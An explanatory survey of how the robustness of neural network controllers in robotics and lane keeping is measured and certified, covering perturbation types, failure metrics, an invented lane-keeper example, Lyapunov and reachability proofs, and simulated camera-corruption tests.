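# How robust neural network controllers are to perturbed inputs and parameters in robotics and automated driving

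## What is perturbed and how failure is counted

A neural network controller, also called a policy, is a trained network that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. It might turn camera images into steering angles, or joint positions into the motions of a robot arm. The plant is everything the commands act on, including the vehicle or robot body, its motors, and the road or workbench around it. Engineers who use such a network don't have to write out rules for driving or grasping, but they can't tell by inspecting the network what it will do when the light changes or a tyre wears down. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, defines robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. This definition doesn't specify which disturbances, how large they are, or what counts as performance.

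### The closed loop and how controllers learn

On a real machine, the controller works in a closed loop. In a car, for example, the camera delivers an image, the network computes a steering angle, the car turns, and the next image shows the road from a slightly different place. Because each command affects the next input, the loop may correct an error or make it grow. A test on recorded images has no such loop, since the next image is the same whatever the network commands. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) distinguishes model-level tests, which compare a network's outputs on stored images with and without the perturbation, from system-level tests, in which the car drives through a simulator and the testers record what happens to it.

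The two main ways to train a controller are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the network learns to reproduce the expert's commands. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits the network to recorded pairs of observation and command. DAVE-2, a small lane-keeping network used in many driving studies, is trained this way on recordings of a human driver. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. A reward function scores every step, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. This training includes many of the controller's own mistakes, though usually only under a simulator's physics, whereas the recordings used for behaviour cloning may not include any views from the wrong side of the lane.

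A small error on the expert's data doesn't guarantee a small error on the road. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls these on-expert error and trajectory error, and a model-level test can only measure something like the first. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the gap between them can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even for a plant in which disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own plant steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which plant is the real one. A smooth, deterministic network that copies the demonstrations well must then destabilise one of the two. When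 they simulated such a system, sending no commands did better in the long run than any of the learned controllers. This is a constructed hard case, and it doesn't follow that an ordinary lane keeper behaves so badly. They also show ways to avoid the problem, such as using demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states, or networks that commit to several actions at a time.

### Where the perturbation enters

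An input perturbation changes what the controller observes but not the true state. For example, a car may be in the middle of its lane while its camera image is blurred or its position estimate is wrong. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated control tasks, represents this as a function D that turns the true state s into a disturbed state D(s). The controller chooses its action from D(s), but the system's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

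A weight perturbation changes the trained network's parameters through added noise, deleted connections, rounding to fewer bits or memory faults. A plant perturbation changes the system being controlled, including its mass, friction, motor strength, control rate or the camera's mounting angle.

An action perturbation alters a correct command between the network and the motor, so the machine executes it with noise, late or not at all. The type of fault matters a good deal. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on forty simulated manipulation tasks. These models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. On average, the models kept 47.72% of their undisturbed success rate when commands were delayed and 70.16% when commands were dropped. Delay was worse than dropping for every model.

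The divisions between these types are partly a matter of convention. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests noisy observations, noisy actions and scaled body mass separately, but notes that action noise can also be seen as a change in the environment. The network cannot distinguish an error added by a motor from a force exerted by the road. A shifted camera is a plant perturbation if the shift is treated as a change in its mounting, but Chen and colleagues class it as a vision perturbation because they apply it to the images. Comparing "vision" scores across papers therefore requires checking which perturbations each paper includes in that category.

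"Parameter" causes even more confusion, because it can mean either a network weight or a physical property such as mass or friction. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) use it for the network's weights, and they delete some of them to measure the effect on performance. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) claim robustness to parameter variations, by which they mean changes in mass and friction. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also uses the physical sense in its term "dynamics parameter". Two papers that report robustness to parameter changes may therefore have run entirely different experiments.

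### Counting failure

The coarsest measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the machine finishes its task. The completion rate measures how much of the route a car covered before failing, so it distinguishes a car that leaves the road at the first bend from one that leaves it at the last. Lambertenghi and colleagues also sort failures into "out of road", when the car leaves its lane, and "out of time", when it hasn't finished after 200 seconds. For robot arms, *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit. Putting an object into a container counts as five equal stages, from reaching for the object to having it inside.

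Finer measures describe how the car drove. Cross-track error is the sideways distance from the reference path. Jitter is meant to capture unsteady steering, but its definition varies. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide the rate of change of cross-track error by the lane width, which measures how fast the car moves sideways and reflects steering-wheel movement only indirectly. They compute jitter only for runs that did not fail. This is reasonable, but a harsher perturbation could then show less jitter only because the worst runs are left out of the average.

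Conversely, averaging errors over whole runs can understate the advantage of a controller that survives longer. In a control task where the plant is unstable without feedback, *Praxist* (2026) compares two controllers that use feedback with a baseline that has none. The two survived 18% and 22% longer, but their tracking error over the full runs was only 10% and 5% lower, because the extra time consisted largely of near-failure steps. When every run was cut off at the point where the baseline failed, the improvement was roughly 40%. However, this cutoff discards the late steps, where the two feedback controllers differ most from each other.

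In reinforcement learning, the standard measure of performance is the return, the total reward over one episode. If J(0) is the average return without a perturbation and J(ε) is the average at perturbation strength ε, retained performance is J(ε)/J(0). The same formula works for success rates. Ranking models by retained performance can reverse their order on clean runs. Of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of clean runs and CogACT in 94%. Averaged over all 22 perturbations, AVA-VLA fell to 49.67% and CogACT to 58.33%, so they retained about 52% and 62%. The ratio needs more care with returns than with success rates, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding one point to the reward at every step changes J(ε)/J(0) even though the robot moves exactly as before.

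A single strength says little about what happens at the next one up, so testers often run a scale of severity levels (camera corruptions usually have five) and summarise the resulting curve. The area under it is one such summary. With tested strengths ε₀ to ε_K, the trapezoidal rule gives

area = Σ ½·[J(ε_k) + J(ε_{k+1})]·(ε_{k+1} − ε_k), summed from k = 0 to K − 1.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide this by the width of the range and by the benchmark's nominal maximum, which is 1 for success rates and 1,000 for scores. They call the result clean-normalised, although they do not divide by each controller's own clean result. A controller that is mediocre without any perturbation is therefore at a disadvantage, which using J(ε)/J(0) would have removed.

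Another measure of robustness is the smallest perturbation that causes failure. For walking robots, *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) reports the disturbance magnitude in each direction at which survival drops to 50%. If more than half the runs survive the strongest disturbance tried, the experiment gives only a lower bound on this threshold. The paper also averages survival over a grid of six directions and ten magnitudes, but treats this average as secondary because it depends on the chosen grid; adding weak pushes, for example, would raise the average for the same robot.

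Robustness can be measured in the average case or the worst case. Random noise shows the typical effect of a perturbation of a given size. To search for the most harmful perturbation, an algorithm computes an optimised one from the network's gradients. One of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, R2-Dreamer, scored a normalised area of 0.873 on simulated manipulation under random noise, and 0.468 under the most damaging of five optimised perturbations. Another, Dreamer-InfoNCE, did better than R2-Dreamer under random noise (0.930) but worse under its own most damaging perturbation (0.427). Which agent is more robust therefore depends on whether the concern is a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack.

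### A lane keeper small enough to solve

An invented example makes the differences concrete. A car drives along a straight road at v = 10 m/s. Its distance from the lane centre is e, its heading relative to the road is ψ, its steering angle is δ, and its wheelbase is L = 2.7 m. For small angles,

e′ = vψ, ψ′ = vδ/L, δ = −(k1·e + k2·ψ),

where a prime means the rate of change over time, k1 = 0.05 and k2 = 0.6. The two gains play the part of a network's weights, though no real network is this simple. Combining the equations gives e″ + 2.22e′ + 1.85e = 0, the equation of a damped spring, so the car returns to the centre from any small offset.

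If the measured e is 0.3 m too large, the car settles 0.3 m to one side, whatever the gains and the speed. It stops drifting only when the steering angle and heading are both zero, which requires a measured e of zero and hence a true e of −0.3 m. Without that fault, adding 0.01 rad (a little over half a degree) to every steering angle makes the car settle 0.2 m off centre, where k1·e = 0.01 cancels the added angle. Halving k1, which is a weight perturbation, then doubles the offset to 0.4 m. Testing each change separately would miss this effect, because with k1 halved and no steering error the car still returns to the centre.

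| Invented perturbation | Change in the steering command on a recorded frame | Where the car settles |
|---|---|---|
| Measured e off by 0.3 m | 0.015 rad | 0.3 m off centre |
| The same, with k1 halved | 0.0075 rad | 0.3 m off centre |
| Steering off by 0.01 rad | none | 0.2 m off centre |
| The same, with k1 halved | none | 0.4 m off centre |

The middle column shows what a model-level test would measure. By this standard, halving the gain makes the car twice as robust to the sensor error, but the car still drifts exactly as far on the road. The steering error doesn't show up in the recorded frames.

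The example also shows the difference between the average and the worst case. If a new error in measured e is drawn at random between −0.3 and 0.3 m twenty times a second, the errors mostly cancel and the car wanders by about 2.5 cm (root mean square). A constant error of 0.3 m moves the car twelve times as far, which is very nearly the worst this budget allows.

Suppose also that the car has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Ignoring a slight overshoot, the smallest constant steering error that takes it out of the lane is then 0.0425 rad, or half that if k1 is halved. For errors below both values, both versions of the controller have a 100% success rate and differ only in cross-track error.

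In the last case, the steering responds to readings that are τ seconds old. If τ is too large, the corrections arrive so late that the car swings from side to side more and more widely. A standard frequency calculation gives the limit. At 10 m/s, the loop's gain falls to one at 2.36 rad/s, where 1.23 rad of phase remain before the corrections start to amplify the oscillation, so the loop tolerates a delay of 1.23/2.36, or about 0.52 s. At 20 m/s, the frequency doubles and the remaining phase stays the same, so the limit halves to 0.26 s. The car travels 5.2 m during the maximum delay at both speeds.

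### Budget, unit and task

This controller therefore tolerates half a second of delay at one speed but not at another. Every robustness figure is meaningful only with its budget (the largest perturbation allowed), the unit of that budget and the task.

Units are most easily confused for ε, the limit on perturbation size. Pattanaik and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, on states scaled to lie between 0 and 1, while Zhang and colleagues limit the change to each image value separately. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a change of 0.1 to every value has a Euclidean length of about 11, so the same ε can allow perturbations whose lengths differ by a factor of about 100.

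Measured robustness also depends on the task, even when the perturbation method is the same. ul Abdeen and Jin applied the same gradient-based input perturbation to several simulated walkers. The one-legged Hopper's return fell to near zero from ε = 0.5 onward, while HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, kept around 1,500 of its roughly 2,500 points at ε = 2.0. Part of that difference may come from the task rules rather than the networks, because the standard Hopper task ends when the robot falls and the HalfCheetah task does not. When *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated bodies with muscles, compares controllers from different training approaches, it keeps the success conditions and the type and scale of the perturbations identical within each task. It excludes the results of these comparisons from its overall robustness scores.

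### Distribution shift and its stand-ins

Operators worry about distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller meets in use and those in its training data. Examples include low sun on a wet road, a worn tyre, and a camera that someone knocked while washing the car. These conditions occur in combinations and amounts that nobody has measured. A perturbation test replaces them with a change that the tester can specify, adjust and repeat. This makes the experiment possible, but whether the result carries over to the road has to be tested separately.

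Most of the direct evidence on whether robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural ones comes from image recognition, without a closed loop, and it is mixed. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which resistance to artificial blur predicted resistance to real blur very well, and others in which resistance to the usual artificial corruptions had no correlation with resistance to natural ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using fifteen artificial corruptions and photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across networks, the average artificial score and the real score had a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow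 alone, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog (0.680) much better than artificial fog did.

The overall figure probably overstates how useful the artificial tests are, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, and a network that is better at street scenes in general will tend to do better on both sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) guards against this by fitting a line to the scores of ordinary networks and correlating only the deviations from that line. Even a high correlation lets us predict only which network will do better, not how often any of them will fail.

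For robots, the best evidence in favour of such tests comes from Sedlacek and colleagues. They ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, using three vision-language-action models on seven tasks under five visual and physical perturbations. Progress in simulation closely tracked progress on the real arm, both overall and under each perturbation. This helps anyone who can't run hundreds of real trials, and it covers closed-loop behaviour, which the image studies do not. The study validates the simulator, but the researchers tested even the real arm only on changes they had chosen beforehand.

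## Mathematical proofs of robustness and of failure

Trials cover only the perturbations tested, whereas a certificate is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every perturbation within specified bounds, for example that the car stays within half a metre of the lane centre. The proof needs a model of the plant and holds only for that model. The methods that need almost no model prove the least about driving.

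### Bounding a single step

The simplest certificate concerns the network alone. A controller π has Lipschitz constant L if a change in its input never changes its output by more than L times as much:

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

One way to find such an L is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. This works if the activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between the layers, have a slope of at most one. Three layers that each stretch by at most 2 give L = 8. The true constant may be much smaller, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. The calculation leaves out the plant, so it bounds only the immediate change in the controller's output. With L = 0.1 rad per metre, a position reading that is wrong by 0.3 m immediately changes the steering command by at most 0.03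 rad.

What the car does over the next two seconds is another matter. Let e_k be the gap between the disturbed run and the undisturbed run after k commands. If each step multiplies the gap by at most a and adds at most d, then

e_{k+1} ≤ a·e_k + d, and so e_k ≤ a^k·e_0 + d·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)).

At 20 commands per second, two seconds make 40 steps. With a = 1.1, the initial gap can grow to about 45 times its size over those steps, and the disturbances can add another 443d. With a = 0.95, the initial gap shrinks to 13% of its size, and the disturbances add at most 20d, however long the car drives.

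The network's Lipschitz constant doesn't determine whether errors shrink or grow. Take the plant x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, where x is an offset that the controller should remove. The controller u = −0.1x multiplies the offset by 0.9 at every step, while u = +0.1x multiplies it by 1.1. Both controllers have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, so a useful proof has to account for the direction in which the controller changes x.

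### A matrix inequality for lane keeping

A Lyapunov function does this. It is a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the plant above with u = −0.1x, V = x² works because each step multiplies V by 0.81. For a neural network, it is difficult to show that V falls for every possible output of the activation functions.

Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, verified the robustness and safety of a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. They trained it to imitate a model predictive controller, a program that picks each steering angle by optimising over the car's predicted motion. The program was given the car's future speed, which is available in recorded data but not on the road. The network receives only the car's offset from the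 lane centre at a point ahead and its heading error.

Their plant model ignores tyre slip and has four state variables: the offset, its rate of change, the heading error and the yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). Speed appears in the equations because a faster car moves sideways more quickly at the same steering angle. The true speed may differ from the assumed one, and they write this difference as an extra signal w = Δ·v, where v depends on the state and the steering, and Δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The method allows Δ to change at every step, so it covers a driver who keeps adjusting the speed.

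The proof handles the activation functions similarly. The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope one, which makes it "sector-bounded". After shifting and scaling, each activation output q_i is no larger in size than its input p_i, so p_i² − q_i² ≥ 0. The proof uses only this inequality, so it covers any function in the same sector but can fail for a controller that is stable.

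All the ingredients are now quadratic. With ζ for the car's state and the network's memory together, they look for a matrix P that defines V = ζᵀPζ, and for multipliers M1 and M2, such that

V(ζ_{k+1}) − ρ²·V(ζ_k) + (activation term with M1) + (speed term with M2) ≤ 0

for all values of the signals. The activation and speed terms are never negative, so V must shrink by at least ρ² per step. Since the unknown matrices enter linearly, this is a linear matrix inequality, and standard software can search for a solution. A solution proves that the error after k steps is at most √cond(P)·ρ^k times the initial error, where cond(P) is the ratio of P's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Quan and colleagues set ρ = 0.9, the same rate as in the example above. The factor in front matters too. If cond(P) were 10,000, the guarantee would allow the error to grow a hundredfold at first and wouldn't bring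 it below its initial size for 44 steps.

The printed inequality contains what looks like a slip. It includes the road-curvature input but has no term to offset it, and in that form it can't have a solution. The decay result therefore makes sense only for a straight road. A second inequality supplies the missing term and gives the guarantee for bends, in the form of a reachable set, a region that the state cannot leave. The bound on V then follows

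σ_{k+1} = ρ²·σ_k + μ_d·‖d‖² + μ_φ·‖φ‖²,

where d is an outside disturbance and φ the curvature input. This is the recursion from the start of the section again, with squared quantities. At ρ = 0.9, a constant disturbance contributes at most 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times, its one-step amount. They set both weights μ to 1 and limited d to 0.01 in each of its two components, so its total contribution to σ stays below about 0.001. Dividing σ by a number computed from P and taking the square root gives the limit on the lane offset.

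For this model, the calculation proves stability under speed errors and gives a limit on the offset under bounded disturbances, but Quan and colleagues don't state how large a speed error the proof allows. They recorded road curvatures on Korean highways with a real vehicle but ran the network only in MATLAB simulations. They trained it at speeds between 70 and 100 km/h and tested it on speeds and bends that weren't in the training data. On the new roads, the network followed the lane slightly differently from the model predictive controller, and its offset stayed within the computed limit.

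### Computing every reachable state

Reachability methods follow all possible runs at once instead of searching for V. They start with a set of states, such as a box, and compute limits on the network's output over that set. They then pass the set and these limits through the plant equations to get a new set that encloses every possible next state, and repeat the process up to a chosen time limit. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, no run from the starting set can reach it within that time. If one does, the controller may be unsafe, or the enclosures may be too large.

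Enclosures grow when the calculation ignores how quantities depend on one another. In the earlier example with u = −0.1x, if x lies between −1 and 1, the command u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding the two ranges gives −1.1 to 1.1, because the sum includes cases where the controller pushes x the wrong way. The true next range is −0.9 to 0.9. After 40 such steps, the computed range is about 45 times as wide as the initial one, even though the true range has shrunk.

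Verification tools differ mainly in how they avoid this. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools from that year's comparison of closed-loop tools. CORA encloses states in polynomial zonotopes, shapes with curved boundaries that preserve many of the dependencies. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach approximate the plant's motion by polynomials with guaranteed error limits, and CROWN-Reach also splits the starting box into smaller pieces and checks them in parallel. The fourth tool, immrax, propagates intervals or many-sided shapes and treats the controller as acting continuously.

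The benchmark problems are small. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another, and the plant has six state variables. The lead car starts to brake, and the tool must show that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 commands. In another benchmark, a network with a single layer of 500 neurons steers a simplified car to a target within ten seconds. The car's possible starting states form a box that measures 0.05 in each position coordinate and 0.01 in both heading and speed. Covering a square of side 1 takes 400 such boxes. Also covering a range of half a radian in heading and one unit in speed takes two million.

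Recent progress has been in speed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records tools running up to ten times faster than the year before on some problems. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller improvement, with CORA and another tool, NNV, becoming slightly faster on selected benchmarks. A new tool, immrax, also joined that year. The 2026 edition kept the same twelve benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report notable speedups for JuliaReach on some of them. Faster tools may be able to handle larger problems, but these comparisons can't show how much larger.

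*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) still described scalability as the central obstacle, saying that current solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines. Verification scales better for a network in isolation, because programs can compute linear bounds on its output on graphics processors and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Akinwande and colleagues extend this approach to the closed loop of network and plant. They write out all the time steps as one large calculation and enclose the plant's nonlinear terms between linear functions. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, then chooses whether to split a range of states or to fix whether a particular neuron is active. Its bounds remain formulas in the starting state, which preserves the link between the state x and the control input u from step to step.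 They report significant improvements over earlier tools on their test problems.

### Guaranteeing a minimum return

The methods so far need equations for the plant, but in reinforcement learning there is often only a simulator, which can produce runs but no equations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) starts from sampled runs instead. An adversary chooses the input perturbations, a setting known as a state-adversarial decision process.

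Their method first adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation. The noise makes a small shift hard to detect, because the shifted and unshifted observations have largely overlapping distributions. The total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, is at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

for a shift of size ε, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then look for the worst performance among all distributions of runs within that distance. This set is larger than the set an adversary could actually produce, so the answer can only be too pessimistic. The calculation reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, which they estimate from unattacked runs, with a margin for sampling error that holds with 99% probability.

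A simplified version of the guarantee shows how quickly it weakens as the perturbation budget ε grows. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return can't fall by more than the total variation distance. The experiments in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, used σ = 0.05 and tested budgets up to 1. With that σ, the average return can fall by at most 0.38 for ε = 0.05, 0.68 for ε = 0.1 and 0.95 for ε = 0.2. Over most of the tested range, a guarantee on the average return is therefore close to the lowest possible return, so the differences found between controllers there probably reflect how bad the worst runs were.

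They extend earlier work by accounting for risk. They bound (1/β)·log E[exp(βR)], where R is the return, instead of the average return. For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises variable returns. Training with a negative β generally raised the guaranteed minimum, even when they evaluated the controller by its average return. In Lunar Lander, the guarantees improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. They explain this using a third task, in which a controller decides when to repair a deteriorating machine. A cautious controller repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overly cautious one lowers its return by making unnecessary repairs.

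These certificates apply only to the controller with the added noise, in the simulator that produced the samples, so they do not cover a change in mass or friction. Li and colleagues also assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. They cite a 2021 result by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who proved for one kind of smoothing that the adversary can be assumed to use its whole budget at the first step. Even where that result holds, the budget covers the entire episode. A constant sensor offset over 200 steps uses √200, or about 14, times its own size, so a budget of 0.1 permits a constant offset of only about 0.007.

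A proof about single steps can cover a whole run when the controller picks from a short list of actions. CROP, a 2022 method from Li and colleagues, measures the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions and derives how large a perturbation must be to reverse their order. If every perturbation during a run stays below that size, the controller takes the same actions it would have taken without them, and the machine moves the same way. This argument doesn't apply to a steering angle, because almost any change in the image changes the angle a little.

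### Proving that a controller fails

A single bad run is enough to prove that a controller is unsafe, whereas a proof of safety must cover every possible run. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for bad runs in two standard tasks, where the controller must swing up and balance either a pendulum or a pole on a moving cart. They compared deep networks with much smaller networks and with short formulas, both of which people often prefer because they are easier to inspect. They also changed the simulator's integration scheme (the rule that computes the next position and speed) or shortened its time step.

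Their search starts with an evolutionary algorithm that tries starting states and keeps those that lead to the largest penalties. If the resulting run seems to repeat itself, they write down equations that require each state to lead to the next and the last to lead back to the first. A numerical solution satisfies these equations only approximately. To prove that an exact loop exists nearby, they show that a correction procedure similar to Newton's method brings all points in a small ball closer together and keeps them inside it. The procedure therefore has exactly one fixed point in the ball, and that point is the loop. They carry out every calculation with intervals that are certain to contain the exact values, so rounding errors can't invalidate the proof.

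In the pendulum results, average return did not reveal worst-case performance. The averages below come from 100 episodes, and each worst case is the lowest return that the search found over a run of 1,000 steps. The best possible return is 0.

| Pendulum controller | Average, training scheme | Average, other scheme | Worst found, training scheme | Worst found, other scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
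| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 | −401 |
| Network of 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −927 | −747 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 | −5,391 |

The published formula matches the deep network's average return in the training simulator, but its worst run is twice as bad, and under the other numerical scheme the pendulum can keep swinging forever. Cyranka and colleagues prove that such loops exist under both schemes for time steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 s. These steps are shorter than the 0.05 s used in training, so they bring the simulation closer to the continuous equations of motion. Numerical error in the training simulator therefore didn't cause the loops and, if anything, hid them.

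One of Cyranka and colleagues' own formulas scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps in the training simulator. That equals −π² per step, the reward for a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving, so the formula apparently left it there for the entire run. A slight push might have been enough to free it. But they also prove that a loop, which is harder to dismiss, exists at the training settings for a formula they tuned by gradient descent.

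The search also found bad runs for the deep networks. With the time step halved and the other integration scheme, the cart-and-pole network had an average penalty of 761 with a standard deviation of only 18, but from one starting state its penalty reached about 396,000. Nearly all of that must come from the squared speeds in the penalty, since the pole's angle adds at most one point per step. The rule that ends an episode when the cart goes too far was also switched off, so the cart could run away indefinitely, whereas on a real track it would have hit the end long before.

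Cyranka and colleagues could not prove the penalties for the bad runs of the deep cart-and-pole network. Its layers have 400 and 300 neurons, and the intervals grew too wide to be useful over a long run. They did prove that the network has loops, but the ones they show at the training step size are small, fairly harmless oscillations with the pole nearly upright. The evidence for its worst runs comes from ordinary numerical simulation. They conclude that larger controllers are more robust, but they tested only two tasks and derived the small controllers from the large ones.

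### Changes to the weights

All of these proofs treat the network's weights as exact. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, include a set of disturbances to the plant in their problem definition, but their controller is one fixed function. A proof of robustness to perturbed weights would have to cover a family of networks. Because the weights of successive layers multiply one another, the enclosures would also grow even faster.

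Simple arithmetic can bound the effect of small changes to the last layer's weights. Suppose 100 tanh neurons feed one steering output, and rounding changes each of the 100 connecting weights by at most 0.0001. Each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so the steering command changes by at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 rad, whatever the car is doing. Any proof that covers command disturbances of up to 0.01 rad therefore also covers the rounding. In the invented lane keeper of the previous section, a constant error of 0.01 rad moved the car 0.2 m off centre. The argument doesn't help with a memory fault that turns a weight of 0.1 into one of a billion, because no useful bound on weight changes is that large.

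A controller can be proven stable and still leave the lane, so the choice of property to prove matters as much as the perturbation budget. Without delay, the invented lane keeper is stable for every positive k1 and k2, so a stability certificate would still hold if k1 fell by 99%. With a steering error of 0.01 rad, however, the car settles 0.01/k1 from the centre, which exceeds its margin of 0.85 m once k1 falls below about 0.012, a loss of roughly three quarters.

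Some controllers change their own weights while driving. In *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, Mukherjee, Gonultas and colleagues (2024) combine a conventional adaptive controller with a network that learns to cancel disturbances. They update the network's last layer continuously and its inner layers in batches. For a linear vehicle model at constant speed, they prove a limit on how far the car's motion can depart from that of an ideal reference system. The proof covers weight changes made by the learning rule but doesn't cover changes from other sources, such as rounding or faulty memory. They also tested the controller on a small real car with sensor noise, disturbed steering signals and obstacles on the floor. It remained stable, while two of the controllers they compared it with did not.

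### Simplified plants and missing cameras

The controllers in this section all receive a few numbers, such as an offset and a heading, rather than camera images. Most of the plants they control have between two and six state variables. An obvious objection is that the proofs are not about vehicles that people actually drive.

Disagreements between the tools support this. In the 2025 comparison, Manzanas Lopez and Althoff note that immrax reached different results from the others on two benchmarks because it represented the problem differently. The likely reason is that its controller is continuous, while the other tools hold each command until the next sample. The pendulum study is stronger evidence, because changing the integration scheme alone turned a controller that settles into one that never does. Akinwande and colleagues verify a plant that advances in fixed steps by one such scheme,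 so extending their certificate to continuous motion would also require a bound on the scheme's error.

One way to handle an unknown part of the plant model is to include it among the bounded perturbations that the proof covers. Quan and colleagues do this with speed, and the same technique can cover tyre wear or a side wind if the size of the effect can be bounded. A larger bound makes the proof harder to find, but a smaller one may not cover the real effect. Another approach is to learn the plant model from data. *Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations* (Cheng, Hu and Liu, 2024) computes reachable sets over several steps for a plant model that is itself a neural network, with bounded errors in the commands. It also proves that a feedback rule exists that keeps these sets bounded. The controller is an optimisation program, tested in simulation.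 Learning the model removes the need for hand-written equations, but the guarantee applies to the learned model and does not cover its differences from the real machine.

For controllers that use cameras, the most practical approach is to divide the system. One network estimates the car's position from the image, and a small controller steers from that estimate. If the estimation error has a known maximum, the closed-loop proof treats the error as a bounded input perturbation and limits the car's offset. The difficulty is proving that the error never exceeds this maximum. No maximum is known for fog or low sun, and tests on recorded images can estimate the error but can't rule out a larger one.

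Applying the noise method directly to images doesn't look promising, because the noise would have to be strong enough to hide the road completely. Changing every value of a 64-by-64 colour image by 0.1 amounts to a total shift of about 11, as calculated in the previous section. Keeping the total variation distance down to 0.68 for a shift of that size would require a σ of about 5.5, while the image values range only from 0 to 1.

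## Graded camera corruptions in simulated lane keeping

No one has yet proved how a network that steers from camera images will behave in fog. Researchers therefore test such networks in a simulator, where they corrupt the images by a chosen amount and check whether the car stays in its lane. The corruptions are general ones, such as blur, noise or a fog filter, unlike adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm fits to one network.

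The tester chooses the corruptions, divides each into severity levels and picks roads that the car can complete on clean images. During a run, a program intercepts every camera frame, corrupts it and passes it to the network, whose commands move the car. The tester repeats this on every road at every level and counts the runs in which the car leaves its lane or runs out of time. Since the roads and the network stay the same, any additional failures should come from the corruption.

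### Which corruptions make a fair test

A corrupted image has to contain enough information to steer by. If a fog filter turned every frame white, the car would leave the road whichever network drove it. For their 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 2,943 papers, reading the most cited and most recent first, and stopped when ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 types of corruption, inspected each by eye and dropped five. They dropped rotation, shearing and reflection because these can distort the road so badly that even a person couldn't choose a steering command. They also dropped two types that use generative models to redraw the whole image, because the results are often unrealistic.

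They may have missed some failures by leaving out generative models. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes tests that used driving images edited by diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. These tests exposed failures on stretches of track where ordinary simulator tests had found no errors.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also set the severity levels by eye. They strengthened each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last readable setting as level 5 and divided the range below it into five equal steps. Level 3 fog and level 3 blur are therefore comparable only in that each is about three fifths of the way to being unreadable. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a later version of the test software, for which three people independently judged whether a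 person could still confidently tell how to drive, and had to agree. This makes the top level less arbitrary, but a readable image may still be one that no camera will ever produce. For example, swapping the colour channels leaves the road visible, but no weather has that effect.

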